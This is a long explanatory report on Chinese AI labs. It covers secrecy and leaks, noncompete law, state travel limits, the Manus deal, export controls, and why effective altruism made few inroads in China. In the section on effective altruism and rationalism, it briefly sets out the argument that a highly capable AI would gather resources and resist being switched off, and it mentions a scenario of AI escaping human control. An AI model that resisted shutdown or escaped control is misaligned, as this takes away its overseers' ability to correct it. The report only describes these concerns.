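National feeling is least useful for explaining why some labs release weights and others don't. ByteDance and DeepSeek are both Chinese but differ on releasing weights, and Alibaba's approach changed between August and November. Amazon also appealed to national feeling when it promoted Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Pride may help a founder decide to train a frontier model and help the staff enjoy releasing it, but whether the company releases the weights seems to depend on its business.

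The state may gain more say. 刘 reports that its AI fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which was less than 2% of the total but came with a vote. So far Beijing seems content with openness, and its October 2026 draft export controls on AI would exempt technology that companies have already made public, according to AsiaOne.

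## Secrecy, noncompete agreements and limits on travel

Much of an AI lab's knowledge is held by its employees, who can pass it on in conversation, when they change jobs or on trips abroad. Companies try to prevent this with secrecy rules and contracts, and the Chinese state has added limits on travel. Some of the researchers who trained DeepSeek's models reportedly need official permission to go abroad, even though anyone abroad can download the models' weights.

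### Secrecy inside the labs

American labs publish less about their flagship models than most Chinese labs do, and seem to share less with their own staff. The engineer Calvin French-Owen called OpenAI a very secretive place, with several chat workspaces that had different permissions. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1 in 2024, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The newspaper said OpenAI tightened security further after DeepSeek released R1, and kept some of its technology on offline computers.

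In April 2024 OpenAI also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a document about safety sent to outside researchers for comment. The next month Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

A similar dispute began in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside group that evaluates models. He said that talking to METR was the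 job. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities or certain managers, but it doesn't clearly cover conversations with a private evaluator.

The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the case is closer to spying than to the researchers' dispute over what they could tell an evaluator.

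Chinese labs seem to restrict their staff's access to information less than Western labs do, since several give interns the same access as permanent employees. This requires a lot of trust in interns. In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern it accused of sabotaging colleagues' training runs, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). That December the intern won a best paper award at NeurIPS for work done at ByteDance.

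Chinese labs also let information out by using American tools. Nathan Lambert met developers who build with Claude, which sends their work to an American company's servers. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site summarising a Gizmodo report. Anthropic had counted more than 23 million such requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It said they contained names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of users. The regulator's concern, which differed from Anthropic's, was that confidential data had reached a foreign model.

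### What Chinese law allows in a noncompete

A noncompete agreement bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, allows these agreements for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have a duty of confidentiality. The restriction can last up to two years after the person leaves, and the employer must pay monthly compensation throughout. If the employer is responsible for three months of missed payments, the employee can ask a court to end the agreement. A company can therefore have many people sign and decide, when each one leaves, whether keeping that person away from a rival is worth the money.

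Companies in China have used noncompete agreements on junior staff who knew few secrets. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court began applying a new interpretation under which a noncompete doesn't bind an employee who never had access to confidential information. The same month, the labour ministry advised employers that monthly compensation should generally be at least 30% of the employee's average pay over the previous year, or 50% if the restriction lasts more than a year. It also advised that the penalty for breaking the agreement should generally be no more than five times the total compensation. This guidance is only advice, but arbitrators may well refer to it.

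For someone with average monthly pay $w$, a one-year agreement at the 30% rate costs the employer $3.6w$, and the highest recommended penalty is

$$5 \times 0.3 \times 12\,w = 18\,w$$

or a year and a half's pay. A two-year agreement at 50% costs the employer a full year's pay and allows a penalty of five years' pay. A Seed specialist on 10 million yuan a year would receive 3 million yuan for staying out of the industry for a year, and could owe 15 million for breaking the agreement. The sums are smaller if the company counts only salary and leaves out share options, which make up much of these packages.

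At the pace Zhang Chi described, someone who sat out a year would miss two full rounds of training at ByteDance. Researchers may care more about that than about the money.

### How companies enforce the agreements

ByteDance has fought some departing employees over noncompetes but hasn't published its terms, so the sums involved are easier to see in other companies' cases. The best-known is Tencent's case against Xu Zhenhua, a former employee who founded the game company Moonton. In 2018 a Shanghai court ordered Xu to pay Tencent about 19.4 million yuan (about $2.9 million), much of it because of Tencent shares he had received in return for agreeing not to compete. Moonton still succeeded, and ByteDance bought it in 2021 for about $4 billion.

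Ordinary employees have more to fear from such a claim, but they can also win. In 2020 a data analyst named Wang Shan left the financial data company Wind for the video site Bilibili. Wind demanded 2 million yuan, and an arbitration commission awarded it. A district court reduced the penalty to 240,000 yuan, and an appeal court cancelled it in 2022. The appeal judges reasoned that overlapping business registrations don't by themselves make two companies competitors, and that a court should look at what the companies sell and to whom. The Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case, which lower courts are supposed to follow in similar disputes. The reasoning wouldn't help a researcher moving from Seed to Hunyuan, since the two teams plainly compete.

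The employer also has to prove where the person now works. Chinese press reports describe companies filming former staff as they enter a rival's building, or sending parcels there to see who signs for them. Some employees have hidden a new job by having another company pay their social insurance. ByteDance credits some authors under internal aliases, which would make a new job easier to hide, though many Chinese technology companies use aliases for ordinary reasons.

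These agreements evidently didn't stop Tencent from hiring a large group of specialists from Seed. ByteDance may have decided not to pay for their restrictions, or Tencent may have offered enough to cover the risk. To limit hiring by rivals, DeepSeek asked its investors not to poach its staff. Because that condition restricts the companies and not the employees, DeepSeek doesn't have to pay anyone to stay idle.

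### California and London

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, noncompete clauses have been void since the 19th century, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered clauses signed elsewhere. An OpenAI researcher can therefore quit and start at Anthropic the next day. Many scholars partly credit this rule for Silicon Valley's success, because people who change jobs take skills and ideas with them.

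California companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files. A judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI for OpenAI. The order had much the same effect as a noncompete, but it required evidence about a particular person.

Google DeepMind can use noncompetes for its London staff because English courts enforce those that go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's interests. In April 2025 Business Insider, citing former employees, reported that DeepMind had barred some people who worked on Gemini from joining rivals for six months and some senior researchers for a year, on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him in despair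 every week to ask how to escape their noncompetes. Google said it used noncompetes selectively.

Employers can enforce noncompete agreements in both England and China, but generally not in California. Chinese law protects employees better than English law in one respect, because it requires employers to pay them while a noncompete applies. Two people working on Gemini can have very different freedom to leave for a competitor if one lives in London and the other in California. The usual contrast between Western openness to job changes and Chinese control therefore holds for California but not for England.

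### From travel advice to prior approval

China differs more clearly from the West in limiting where researchers can travel. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to Western reporters, and only the exit regulation and the draft export controls are public documents.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders to avoid the US | Anonymous sources, Wall Street Journal |
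| March 2025 | DeepSeek's parent company holds key employees' passports | Anonymous sources, The Information |
| March 2026 | Officials bar two founders of Manus from leaving China | Anonymous sources, Financial Times |
| May 2026 | Some leading researchers at private companies need approval to travel | Anonymous sources, Bloomberg |
| 15 September 2026 | New rules on exit bans take effect | Published regulation |
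| 28 September 2026 | Some executives' spouses and children need approval too | Anonymous sources, Bloomberg |
| 16 October 2026 | Two ministries propose export controls on AI | Published draft |

In 2025, Chinese officials advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials worried that travellers would reveal how far China had progressed, and that the US might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had already arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in 2018. The advice wasn't a formal ban, and it came from local officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based (GZERO Media, 2025). People who did travel had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct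 AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

According to NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China*, The Information reported in March 2025 that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek staff, especially in research and development, to stop them from leaving the country without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. TNW's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers sometimes describe the practice as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, on the grounds that the work may involve state or commercial secrets. The difference matters legally because China's Passport Law forbids organizations to withhold passports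 unlawfully, though an employee who hands one over at an employer's request is unlikely to complain.

By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad (Bloomberg, republished in ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Some engineers had previously had to report their trips but didn't need permission. State companies have long held senior executives' passports, and nuclear scientists and prominent academics have faced similar limits. The agencies now chose people by how important they judged them to be to the country, not just by seniority or employer. Bloomberg couldn't say how many people needed approval, and the industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to its questions.

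Dozens of news sites repeated Bloomberg's story, but that doesn't make it more reliable. However, four newsrooms have reported limits of this kind since early 2025, and their accounts are consistent. It is fairly safe to conclude that approval rules exist for some people, but not that they cover most researchers at any lab.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports, drew public attention to the question of people leaving China. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until summer 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The move made it easier to raise foreign money. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion.

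Chinese officials began investigating early in 2026. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, summoned Manus founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). By April regulators had forbidden foreign investment in Manus, and Meta didn't contest the decision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*.

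Undoing the purchase took months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again and would have to delete some data created since 29 December, the date of the purchase. Moving to Singapore hadn't put the company beyond Beijing's reach, and the government must have had considerably more leverage because the founders were in China during the investigation.

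Manus was not a frontier lab and ran on other companies' models, including Claude and versions of Qwen. Meta could therefore hardly have obtained an important Chinese model by buying it, but it would have gained an experienced team and a popular product, which Beijing evidently wanted to prevent.

Manus probably sped up an existing policy of limiting travel and gave officials an example to cite, but many accounts treat it as the cause of the wider limits. The dates don't support that view, since DeepSeek's staff were handing in passports nine months before Meta bought Manus. Bloomberg's sources also said the approval rules weren't necessarily linked to Manus. New rules on outbound investment appeared in 2026 as well, and Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* notes that neither the text of the rules nor the official explanations mention any particular case, though some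 observers suspected a connection.

### The exit rules of September 2026

On 31 July 2026 the State Council published Order No. 841, a 19-article regulation on entering and leaving China that took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central government departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving after a violation of export control or technology trade rules that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

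Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, describes the exit controls as a power to stop engineers whose expertise threatens security. The text of the regulation is narrower. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, explain that it applies only when there has been a violation, and that officials can't bar someone solely because of their job or employer. The regulation also doesn't create a general approval system for trips abroad, so the approvals that Bloomberg described must rest on some other authority. China's law on state secrets does require approval for people whose employer has formally designated them as handling secrets, but nobody has shown that this law is the basis for the rules at private AI companies.

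The narrow wording gives researchers limited protection. An exit ban for technology violations has no fixed length, whereas bans for passport fraud or crimes abroad last between six months and three years. Authorities must normally tell the person the reasons for the ban and how to appeal, but they can skip this in cases involving national security. Song and Guan also advise companies to consider whether a conversation, remote access or cloud storage could count as transferring controlled technology, so an engineer might commit a violation without carrying anything across a border. An older law also allows government departments to stop anyone who may endanger national security from leaving the country, even if the person has committed no violation.

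Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly China uses its power to restrict travel (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). There may not have been any cases yet. By 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that follows trade controls, had found no detailed implementing rules and no reported use of the power.

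Bloomberg reported on 28 September that, under a separate measure, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips abroad. According to the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026), Bloomberg described this as less than a complete ban and didn't know whether it covered the families of everyone on the list. The new regulation has no provision on these families. If the report is right, a person whose own trip is approved may have to leave relatives behind, which makes it much riskier not to come back.

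### Why weights can leave

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) summarises an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, which said people abroad could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The controls would cover transferring the technology itself or installing it on servers overseas, but open-source releases would receive automatic licences. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

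Six days after the draft appeared, the same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Both companies had been releasing and licensing models this way for years, so little changed in practice. But the process now includes a formal state step, and a ministry that issues licences automatically could later stop issuing them.

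A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 made a similar distinction. It would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

Releasing a finished model reveals less than the people who built it could. The weights don't include the training data, failed experiments, plans for the next model or, as Liang has argued, the team's experience. American labs that are already ahead also gain little from an older Chinese model, and each release wins China users and influence abroad.

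Protecting technical knowledge doesn't fully explain the travel limits, because the government also lets Chinese labs publish their methods, which help competitors more than model weights do. If its main aim were to keep that knowledge secret, it would have restricted technical reports first. The limits make more sense as a way to keep experienced people in China and out of foreign detention. They may also protect facts that no lab publishes, such as how many chips it has and where they came from, which interest the American officials who enforce the chip controls.

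There may also be no single plan. The planning commission handled Manus, the commerce and science ministries wrote the export draft, and local officials gave the first travel warnings. Each may have been responding to a different concern.

### Careers and contact abroad

The approval rules could help Chinese companies keep their staff. Someone on the list would now find it much harder to move to Meta, as researchers from Qwen and Seed have done. But the list doesn't stop Tencent from hiring ByteDance's people, which is the more common problem.

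Officials reportedly restrict travel for researchers they consider important, so a doctoral student can probably travel freely while a team leader may not. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions may therefore leave China earlier in their careers, which would deprive Chinese labs of the kind of people they like to hire. Researchers already abroad may also hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again, although nobody has measured an effect on returnees.

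Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis quoted by Prior, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than limits on money, partly because some engineers will refuse overseas jobs for fear of an indefinite ban. Opening a foreign office is also becoming more complicated, because the 2026 investment rules bring overseas staff postings, training and technical guidance under export control, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*. A start-up that wanted to follow Manus to Singapore would have to consider both the travel limits and the investment rules before moving its engineers.

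The limits affect ordinary contact between researchers less than they would in a more secretive industry, because Chinese engineers still publish papers and code, write blogs and answer questions online. They mainly lose conversations at conferences and in other labs, where people discuss unpublished results. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* reports that Liang declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, though it isn't known whether anyone told him to. People who must describe their foreign contacts to officials are also likely to tell those contacts less.

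American policy also limits travel. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has kept out many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US links to China's military. Other Chinese researchers have missed conferences because their visas came too late. Some contact would therefore be lost even if Beijing let everyone travel.

Foreigners can still go to China. Lambert's group met engineers from most of the leading labs only weeks before Bloomberg reported the approval rules. But such meetings depend on visitors who can afford the trip, and the Chinese companies decide whom they meet.

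## Why effective altruism and rationalism had little influence in Chinese labs

American papers, code and coding tools reach Chinese labs despite travel limits. But effective altruism and rationalism, two movements that helped shape how Western labs think about the dangers of AI, have had much less influence there.

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The movement grew out of Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a group in 2009 whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Rationalism here means the online community around LessWrong, a forum that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started the same year to discuss reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI.

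The two movements came together around an argument about future people. If humanity survives, they may vastly outnumber the people alive now, so slightly lowering existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, could do more good than curing a disease. Rationalists ranked AI high among these risks because a machine much better than people at reaching its goals would probably gather resources and resist being switched off. Both help with almost any goal, and intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Hardly anyone worked on the problem in 2010, so one more person might make a large difference.

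### How the movements reached Western labs

The argument spread through books, forum posts and university groups that ran reading courses. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd co-founded with MacAskill in 2011, told graduates to consider jobs in AI safety and advertised vacancies at the labs. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid for research groups and scholarships.

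Personal contacts mattered even more in the labs' early history. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century.

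OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and thanked the head of Yudkowsky's institute, among others, for reading drafts of the post. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

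Some of OpenAI's researchers then came to think the company was moving too fast. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, they left to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had long funded work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Most of the money in the next round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and at the time effective altruism's most famous donor.

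Effective altruism and rationalism left Western labs with safety teams that do their own research, and with many employees who expect very powerful AI within their working lives. They also got people used to arguing about risk in public. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

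Many people in Western labs reject both movements. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, regularly ridiculed talk of extinction. Altman called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement" in 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Many safety researchers took up the work because they found the technical problems interesting. The movements were able to influence the labs without winning over most of the staff because perhaps a few dozen supporters, many of whom knew each other, were founders, investors or early employees.

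### English texts and the movement's own caution

The most quoted description of the movements in China comes from *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), a post by Lao Mein, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who worked for small companies there. Lao Mein reported looking through the Chinese forums on effective altruism, rationalism and AI safety and finding mostly expatriates and people living outside China, who wrote mainly in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. The post had no links to the forums or figures for their users, and a reader complained that it gave almost no evidence.

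Language can't have been a complete barrier, because Chinese AI researchers regularly read English papers. Some of the main books have also come out in Chinese, including *Superintelligence* in 2015. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions translations of *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Lao Mein begged people never to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which has drawn many Americans to rationalism, but another user replied that a Chinese version already existed and had good reviews.

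More recent texts have reached Chinese readers quickly, though in altered form. Chinese articles about AI 2027, an American scenario in which AI may escape human control, appeared within a day of its publication in April 2025, and a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had about 155,000 views within days. Several articles left out everything about China, and some Zhihu users objected to the scenario's hostile portrayal of their country. Chinese readers encountered the arguments without the meetings, job advertisements and introductions that had led American readers to jobs in AI labs.

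The effective altruism movement had itself chosen to expand slowly in China. Todd (2018), in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, argued against broad outreach there after living in the country for almost a year. His main worry was that first impressions are hard to change. 80,000 Hours was still trying to correct the belief that it mainly told people to earn a lot and give it away, and a similar mistake in China might also attract censors. He added that existing books were out of date and that mass publicity oversimplified the ideas. He thought one deeply involved person could do 100 times as much good as a casual supporter, by making ten times the effort and directing it ten times as well.

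Key terms were also hard to translate. The usual Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign, and ended in the same suffix as the names of political ideologies. One translation of "existential risk" differed by a single character from the Chinese title of the Resident Evil video games. Todd suggested finding about 100 committed people through personal contacts before writing anything for the public. He also suggested quoting Mozi, an ancient Chinese philosopher who called for equal concern for everyone, instead of a modern Western philosopher.

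A commenter in *Question about contacting EAs in China*, another forum thread, wrote that Todd's caution had delayed most such translations for many years. Todd later said he had become more favourable to expansion and wished he had put more emphasis on building a strong local team. Nobody can know what more translations would have achieved, but the people who joined DeepSeek or Moonshot as new graduates in 2023 had been at university during the delay, when similar students in Britain and America could join a local group.

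### Rules and money

Chinese law would have restricted a bolder movement. Since 2017, foreign non-profits have needed an official Chinese sponsor and police registration to open an office in mainland China, and they may not raise money there. Chinese groups need official approval too, and universities control their student clubs. An effective altruism fellowship started at NYU Shanghai in 2022 and ran for two semesters, with about a dozen students in the second. Its advertising left out the movement's name, but it couldn't get approval as a club, partly because of worries about foreign influence, and it stopped.

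A group of Chinese effective altruists has had more success by staying anonymous. In *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, on the American crowdfunding site Manifund, the group asked for $70,000 and said that most of its existing money came from wealthy people in China. One donor, Sasha Cooper, blamed Todd's "outdated and honestly mildly insulting post" for holding the movement back. According to Manifund's *ChineseEA Communities*, the group withdrew $3,934, less than 6% of its goal. It reported more than ten events, typically with about 50 people, and said that organizations in China do better without visible links to foreign platforms.

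Its figures show how little foreign supporters gave through one open appeal, but not how much effective altruists in China raise altogether, since the main donors are private. Lao Mein knew of only one group in China doing technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The group's founder was paying for everything personally and couldn't work out how to apply for Western grants. Lao Mein didn't know why Chinese effective altruists weren't funding the work, and guessed that they and the founder each assumed the other would have got in touch if money was needed.

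The best-documented explanations are the legal limits, the shortage of money, and Todd's caution. They explain why few organizations existed to send worried graduates to Chinese labs, but not why hardly any founder of a Chinese lab came to the ideas by reading alone, as a few Western founders did.

### The appeal of altruism

In a follow-up, *AI Safety in China* (2023), Lao Mein called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and blamed the idea of altruism itself. Lao Mein wrote that people in China see volunteering and giving to charity as naive, because anyone whose time was worth something would be paid for it. According to Lao Mein, they didn't find AI safety particularly strange, so its supporters should drop the link with effective altruism.

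Other people in the two discussions disagreed, including some with Chinese backgrounds. One, who hadn't lived in China since 2015, knew many young people there who cared about equality and doing good, and had given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views and only friendly comments. Someone else pointed out that Chinese schools constantly praise selflessness, for example by teaching children about Lei Feng, a soldier whom the Communist Party made into a model of it. Lao Mein replied that parents and teachers privately tell children it is all an act. Another participant thought Chinese families had learned to distrust people who claim to be morally superior. One dismissed most of the cultural explanations and attributed the lack of AI safety work almost entirely to language.

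None of them had measured anything. Lao Mein promised a later post with many citations, but these two posts had almost none. The claim that Chinese people look down on charity is also hard to reconcile with Tencent's annual donation drive, to which more than 60 million people gave in 2021. But making a small gift through an app is different from choosing a career for the good of humanity, so the drive doesn't show how a Chinese engineer would view effective altruism.

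Even if Lao Mein is right about most people, the explanation is weak, since most Americans don't find effective altruism attractive either, and the movement needed only a small, unusual minority in the right places. Lao Mein's story about colleagues suggests a simpler obstacle, a lack of well-paid jobs in AI safety. When they heard about AI risk, they found it interesting, said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid well, and went back to work. Lao Mein estimated that only 10 to 20 people in China had a job in AI safety, most of them expatriates, and thought the best way to build the field was to hire researchers and overpay them.

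### Leaving social questions to the state

Another possible obstacle is the social contract described in the essay *Mandate of AI*, under which questions about AI's effects on society belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds. When visitors on the 2026 tour asked researchers about their goals, the researchers repeatedly gave the same modest answer, that they wanted to be replaced by AI. Yet the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have said publicly that they are working toward AGI.

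If the essay is right, the movements asked for something that didn't fit a Chinese researcher's job. Effective altruism encourages a 25-year-old engineer to decide what would be best for humanity and then try to change an employer's behaviour. A Chinese engineer may see that as the government's business, or as dangerous. Chinese officials promote AI as a source of growth, and The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) suggests that they may be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed widely read posts about self-driving car crashes.

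The limits on public criticism are much better documented than the researchers' private reasons for saying little to foreign visitors. Those limits allow some discussion of AI risk, since China's best-known computer scientist can warn of extinction at a government-backed conference.

The state alone can't explain why effective altruist and rationalist arguments about AI had so little influence, because they also depend on expecting very powerful AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history and more about efficiency, everyday use and robots. It names Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Liang evidently became interested in AGI without LessWrong's influence, so a founder can share that interest with Western labs without the worry about extinction that came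 with it in London and San Francisco.

### The scandals of 2022 and 2023

Chinese readers who hadn't heard of effective altruism got a poor introduction to it from the news in 2022 and 2023. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. That month OpenAI's board, which included two people with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. The Chinese news service Finance Association wrote that the conflict between the movement's followers and opponents seemed to be the "invisible hand" behind what it called a palace fight.

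Effective altruism also had a political problem in China. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks close to the movement of using their access to the Biden administration to push a hawkish policy and present AI as an arms race. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that strongly opposes that policy, but Open Philanthropy did pay to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, whose researchers supported limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment. Chinese engineers who can't get enough Nvidia chips therefore have a reason to distrust the movement.

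These events came too late to explain why the movement was weak in China to begin with. They may have hurt it at an important time, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and other start-ups were hiring their first staff in 2023. No survey seems to have asked Chinese lab employees what they think of effective altruism, so the size of any damage is unknown.

### Who founded the labs, and when

When the labs were founded probably matters more than any of the scandals. In 2010 few people would invest in a company trying to build AGI, and those who would often had unusual beliefs about the future. By 2023 ChatGPT had shown ordinary investors what a language model could do, so a founder no longer needed backers like Thiel or Tallinn. Zhipu and Moonshot grew out of a data-mining laboratory and DeepSeek out of a hedge fund. They recruited through universities and supervisors they already knew, not through the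 social world that connected Oxford, LessWrong and the Bay Area.

This explanation is an inference from the labs' histories, but it also fits the Western companies. Meta's AI lab, which started in 2013 inside a rich company and was led by LeCun, had little to do with either movement.

### Concordia AI

The clearest Chinese exception is Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). *Brian Tse*, a profile by the research centre GovAI, reports that he wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and advised AI authors on publishing in China. The philanthropy site Giving Compass summarizes an article in which Todd and Tse recommended that effective altruists become specialists on China, mainly to help Western organizations work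 with Chinese ones on AI safety.

Concordia therefore came partly out of the movement, but it approached China much as Todd had advised, working through a few well-placed people instead of mass publicity. It began holding discussions on AI safety in China and publishes English reports on Chinese work in the field. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

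Tse told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that Chinese specialists followed OpenAI's alignment research every day, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about Chinese work. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse rejects the common American argument that safety rules are pointless because China has no interest in them. Concordia's business is bringing the two sides together, so it has reason to stress how seriously China takes AI safety, but the state documents and scientists' statements it collects are public. Lao Mein complained in 2023 that Concordia only recruited and organized people and did no technical research.

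### Scientists, summits and the state

Senior scientists brought concern about AI risk to a much wider Chinese audience than effective altruists did. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace this concern to a small group of technical experts in the late 2010s. The most prominent is Andrew Yao, who set up the Yao class at Tsinghua. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

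Yao isn't the only Chinese scientist who speaks publicly about AI risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who head state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua among the most vocal. The essay calls it silly to assume that these risks aren't discussed in China just because one can't read Chinese.

Yao is also a main organizer of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint warnings. Participants in the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023 and later warned the UN Security Council. Effective altruism contributed indirectly, because Open Philanthropy had funded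 both the group behind the statement and a Californian non-profit that helped arrange the dialogues. The movement's money thus supported efforts involving Chinese professors, though few Chinese students joined the movement.

The Chinese government took up AI safety separately from these movements. Its 2021 ethical norms called for AI to always remain under human control, though its 2023 rules for chatbots were mostly about politically sensitive content. In November 2023, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China signed a declaration that mentioned possible catastrophic harm. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, and in April 2025 its Politburo discussed AI's "unprecedented" risks. State funding for safety research was small. In 2023 the national science foundation offered six grants of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000)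 for work on language models, and two of the six eligible topics were alignment and model evaluation.

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and several Chinese groups competed to become China's equivalent. A coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association won, and it appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It links Tsinghua, state laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its best-known supporters are Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

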